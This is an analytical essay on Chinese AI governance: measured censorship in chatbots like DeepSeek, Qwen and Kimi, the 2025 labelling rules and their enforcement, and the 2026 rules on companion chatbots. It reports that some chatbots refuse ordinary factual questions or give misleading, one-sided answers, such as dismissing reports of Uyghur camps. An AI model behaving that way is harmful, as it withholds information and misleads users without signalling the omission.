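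Their test left out Qwen, but Reporters Without Borders included it in a test of more than 100 questions on about 30 topics, asked from accounts set to New York. The chatbots gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Chinese. According to *Controlling information in the age of AI*, DeepSeek refused most often but was at least direct, while Ernie and Qwen wrote longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation". Counting refusals would make Qwen look better than DeepSeek, but a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing.

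Reporters Without Borders, a campaigning organisation, published examples rather than rates and considered the differences between the chatbots slight. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found larger differences. DeepSeek and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 refused to discuss the trial of the journalist Huang Xueqin, but Ernie and ByteDance's Doubao gave detailed responses. Most of the chatbots had no information about a driver who hit a crowd outside a primary school in Zhejiang. Kimi K2, from the start-up Moonshot AI, gave a detailed answer that drew on WeChat articles that had since disappeared. All these companies work under the same law, so they must have some discretion in how they apply it.

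Foreign models are not a perfectly neutral standard either. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, examined how models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic respond when asked to criticise governments. Their refusal rate for governments that restrict political speech was more than double the rate for freer ones. The foreign models in Pan and Xu's study refused almost nothing, but they were asked for information, which is an easier test than a request for criticism.

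### What coding and mathematics can't show

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group with every reason to be critical, wrote that the three chatbots' technical skills rivalled ChatGPT's. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reports that banks and public universities in Europe and the Middle East increasingly prefer Chinese models because they are cheaper and more flexible. These findings and the Carnegie Endowment's judgment that China has largely caught up are more than enough to reject the strong form of the 2023 prediction.

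A Chinese company could catch up with its rivals even if censorship held its models back. Measuring the effect of censorship would require comparing Chinese models with the ones the same companies would have built without it. American models are a poor substitute for those, because American companies have different chips, staff and budgets.

Tests of coding and mathematics are also about the worst place to look for damage from censorship. Whether a program runs or a proof is valid doesn't depend on how the model answers questions about Taiwan, and a model could lose every fact about June 1989 and still get the same score. These tests show that political control leaves technical reasoning largely intact, which is important and wasn't obvious in 2023, but they can't detect damage to subjects they don't cover.

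Some of the ability of Chinese models may also have come from abroad. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) discusses American threats to sanction Chinese AI companies for stealing intellectual property, and objects that the accusation underplays Chinese innovation, much as Costigan did in 2019. The objection is fair, but to whatever extent a Chinese model learned from an American model's answers, it benefited from text that Chinese censors had never filtered, and its scores would understate how much filtering reduces a model's ability.

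Damage from censorship should be easiest to find where facts and politics mix. *DeepSeek for healthcare*, a medical article, describes asking a recent DeepSeek model whether China's zero-COVID policy had violated civil liberties. The model replied that the policy was scientifically based and had protected the public. This won't matter to a doctor who wants help with a diagnosis, but it should matter to a researcher comparing how countries handled the pandemic, because the answer leaves out one side of the comparison without any sign of the omission. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* describes people turning from search engines to chatbots. Such gaps matter more as this happens, because a search engine shows several sources while a chatbot usually gives one answer.

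In principle, a laboratory could measure the effect of censorship directly. It could train two models with the same computing power, one on all the data it had collected and the other on what remained after applying the Chinese rules, and then test both on history and law as well as code. Waight and Yang ran a related experiment, but they added state media to a model's training data instead of removing banned material, and they measured how favourable its answers became, not how much it knew.

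## Rules on AI-generated content and human-like chatbots

Costigan has also written about controls on two newer products: "slop", the common name for mass-produced, low-quality AI content, and chatbots that act as friends or partners. She published *All the Slop You Could Ever Want* on 6 October 2025 and *Will Beijing Win its War Against AI Slop?* on 26 February 2026. The summary of the February essay contains her remark about the tension between AI content and a controlled cyberspace. It introduces implementation as the next topic but does not include her verdict.

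In *The trashified internet meets AI-generated content*, an essay from around April 2024, Costigan wrote that Chinese regulators see AI content as a source of dangerous political or social messages that anyone can copy instantly. She said they don't want to eliminate it, though, because they also want economic growth and a leading role in setting global standards.

Costigan thought that good labels could help users everywhere. As an example of harmful content, she cited a man in Gansu province who used ChatGPT to write a story about a deadly train crash that never happened. But she warned that the authorities also censor politics and history on the grounds of refuting "rumours". She concluded that China's censorship apparatus might be "oddly well-suited" to limiting junk, and that this would be one good use of a "highly problematic" system. The labelling rules that China introduced the following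 year test that idea.

### What the labelling rules require

The rules took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard that supplies the technical details. They require AI providers to use hidden labels and visible ones, which tell people that AI made what they are seeing or hearing. According to ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*, label text on an image must measure at least 5% of the image's shorter side. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a Morse-style signal for "AI".

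*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, explains that China requires a hidden label in every AI-generated file, but a visible one only where the content might confuse the public. The hidden label is data inside the file that records the provider's name or code, a content number and the fact that AI produced the material. An artist who doesn't want a watermark across a picture can ask for a copy without one, though the hidden label stays in the file. The provider may agree if its user agreement sets out the artist's duty to label the work, and it must keep a record for at least six months.

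Social media platforms must check what people upload and add a visible notice if they find a hidden label, if the user declares that AI made the content, or if their software detects signs of AI. Users must declare AI content when they post it. App stores must ask whether an app generates AI content and check its labelling before they list the app.

### How well the labels work

Big companies moved quickly to label AI-generated content. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) named DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and the social network Xiaohongshu (also known as Rednote) among those that had added watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. But users often prefer images without watermarks, and some companies profit from this. ByteDance's image generator, Dreamina, adds watermarks unless the user pays. The overseas version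 of the company's video generator, Seedance 2.0, leaves watermarks off by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

Hidden labels are easily lost: a screenshot removes them, and converting the file or exporting it from editing software can too. Videos from foreign generators also lack labels that Chinese platforms can read. The platforms then have to rely on detection software, which is less reliable for images that are only partly AI-generated. Qian cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but 55% when AI had edited only part of a real one.

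Detectors also flag human work as AI-generated. Some digital artists have started to livestream themselves drawing to prove they made their pictures. Rednote receives more than 9 million posts a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged even 1% of human posts could mislabel tens of thousands daily. The national standard specifies the size of a watermark but sets no minimum accuracy for detection.

ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Chinese social media in February 2026, and Qian still found many on WeChat and Rednote in June. Neither these impressions from browsing nor the government's figures show what share of AI videos lacks a label. In February the CAC, the internet regulator, announced that it had removed 540,000 items of illegal AI content. ChinaTalk considered this tiny compared with the tens of millions of videos uploaded to TikTok each day, but most of those videos are neither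 illegal nor made by AI, and TikTok doesn't operate in mainland China. A fairer comparison would be with the number of illegal AI videos, which ChinaTalk didn't have.

Enforcement intensified during 2026, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this partly to the labelling requirements. A national campaign against the misuse of AI began in April. In its first phase, the regulator removed more than 6 million items and took action against 14,000 AI products, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported another 5.61 million removals by 2 September. The campaign also covers false news, impersonation, violent material and content that harms minors, so its totals don't measure compliance with the labelling rules.

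Costigan's suggestion about the censorship apparatus looks about half right. ChinaTalk rarely sees political dissent in Chinese AI videos, although slop is everywhere. Censors have long experience finding forbidden names and faces, but a fake video of an ancient town contains nothing forbidden. The state also has reasons to tolerate slop. It promotes AI video as a source of growth, its own broadcasters make some, and clips that mock the United States circulate without much trouble.

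Regulators act faster when AI slop involves subjects the Party cares about. In January 2026 the broadcasting regulator launched a campaign against AI-altered versions of classic television dramas, historical subjects and revolutionary figures. Xiong reports in *The Label Mandate* that seven platforms removed about 4,871 videos within a week.

### The rules on human-like chatbots

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services, its term for AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users. *Use Generative AI; Don't Let It (Ab)use You*, Costigan's essay on the draft, describes the rules in its subtitle as tackling "addiction" to "human-like" products. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July.

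China had long restricted the time minors could spend on video games. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the draft as China's first attempt to apply this approach to AI. Singer and Sheehan add that Chinese policy discussions often cited the American company Character.ai, which a mother had sued after her teenage son became attached to one of its characters and killed himself.

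The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s 2025 draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, covered any public product that simulates human personality, thinking and communication and interacts emotionally with people. Singer and Sheehan pointed out that this could describe nearly every chatbot, since most will respond emotionally if a user wants them to. They doubted that the CAC would burden the whole industry so heavily, and the final version is narrower. It requires "sustained" emotional interaction and excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as they don't involve such interaction. A homework helper is therefore exempt, but it might lose the exemption if a pupil also confided in it every night.

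City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's full translation of the final text, makes it possible to compare the two versions clause by clause.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final version, in force July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | After two hours, a pop-up tells the user to take a break | Every two hours, a message reminds the user of the time spent |
| Suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the chat, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company must intervene and make the same contact, but no human takeover |
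| Minors | Companionship services need a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives for any minor; other human-like services need consent for children under 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of relatives | No such ban; companies must give guidance and risk warnings |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all conversation data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
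| Fines | None specified | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty |

Both versions forbid companies from designing products to replace social contact or encourage dependence. Users must be able to leave a conversation at once, without the chatbot trying to keep them talking. Companies must offer a mode for minors with time limits and summaries for parents. They must assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

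The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had objected to the human takeover because a stranger suddenly joining a conversation that a distressed user thought was private could make things worse. The final version avoids this problem. It also weakens the consent requirement for training data, as Singer and Sheehan had predicted, since almost all Chinese AI companies train their models on users' conversations. But it requires companies to hold more personal data in order to help people in a crisis. Under the draft, companies had to collect emergency contacts only from minors and the elderly, while under the final version they must require information such as age and a guardian or emergency contact from users in general.

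In her 2024 essay, Costigan mentioned a service that simulates a dead relative and noted that its customers at least know what they have signed up for. The draft rules would have banned these services for elderly people, who may be among those who want them most. The final version allows elderly people to use them but bans them for minors.

The largest fine is about $30,000, which is trivial for ByteDance or Alibaba, but the authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reported that both companies were withdrawing user-created characters from their chatbots before the rules took effect. The rules don't ban companions for adults, so the companies went further than required. Supervising huge numbers of these characters may have cost more than the characters were worth.

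It is too early to know whether the rules reduce dependence. Someone who talks to a chatbot for ninety minutes every night will never see a reminder that appears after two hours. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they "only wanted to chat with AI". Many of them presumably have reasons that a pop-up won't remove. In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (2026), the journalist Phoebe Zhang argued that policymakers should find ways to support people who turn to AI for comfort.

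### Protecting users or extending censorship

Singer and Sheehan see the draft as going well beyond content control to address a wider range of social risks. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, similarly write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that regulators have begun to consider how human-like AI affects people's psychology, behaviour and relationships. Costigan's subtitle also presents addiction as the draft's target. Her 2024 essay differs in emphasis from Singer and Sheehan's account because she was interested in how a system built for censorship might also do something useful. Both accounts can be right, because the state can pursue new aims through the same regulator and methods.

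Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) are more critical, treating censorship as the foundation of the whole system. In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, they call it "censorship by design" and argue that the 2023 chatbot rules keep politically sensitive material out of training data, and that vague terms such as "social order" give officials wide discretion. They published this five days before the draft rules on human-like chatbots appeared, so their argument needs to be checked against the draft.

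The draft of China's rules for AI companions already banned content that endangered national security, damaged the nation's honour or spread rumours. Article 8 of the final version adds incitement to subversion, violations of core socialist values and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. The Interim Measures, the 2023 rules for public chatbots, don't name historical nihilism, so the addition could matter for a companion that plays a Red Army soldier and has to improvise history in character. However, a public companion chatbot already had to follow most of these political limits, because the new rules supplement the existing ones, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains.

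Other changes reduced the state's reach. The draft's bans applied to users as well as companies, while Article 8 of the final version covers only companies. The draft also required companies to restrict or cut off users with "major safety risks" and report the matter to the authorities. That phrase could have meant a suicidal teenager or someone planning a protest. The final clause covers risks in the service itself and does not require companies to report users. A government mainly interested in using companions to find dissidents would probably have kept the original clause.

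Monitoring is still a danger. Companies have to recognise when a user is desperate, and similar software could detect anger at the government. Hidden labels carry the same risk. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* summarises an article by the official Yu Yonghe, who says that labelling helps establish who generated content as well as whether AI made it. Viewers don't need to know who made a video to avoid being fooled by it, but the police might need that information. Because other rules require companies to verify users' identities, investigators could use a content number and a provider's records to identify a particular person.

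The police already punish false statements about AI. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (August 2026) described 14 cases, including those of two men who made fake videos of car crashes. A third man wrongly claimed that a company's real video was AI-generated and that a self-driving vehicle had hit a street cleaner. If the police account is accurate, his claims could have hurt the company. But viewers often have to guess whether a video is real, and they may keep their doubts to themselves if they can be punished for guessing wrong. Costigan has a similar worry about rumours, although in this case the police were protecting a business.

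Some Chinese scholars treat protection and political values as compatible. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) compares the draft with laws in New York and California. Xin writes that the American approach lets people decide what relationships they want with AI and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and builds social values into the product.

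California's law has several of the same protections as the Chinese rules. It requires chatbots to tell users that they aren't human, to suggest a break after three hours and to refer people at risk of suicide to sources of help. A censor would seem to gain little from these measures, so censorship is a poor explanation for why the Chinese rules include them. But California adopted them without a list of forbidden political opinions, so the Chinese clauses on subversion and historical nihilism can't be justified as necessary to protect lonely or suicidal users.
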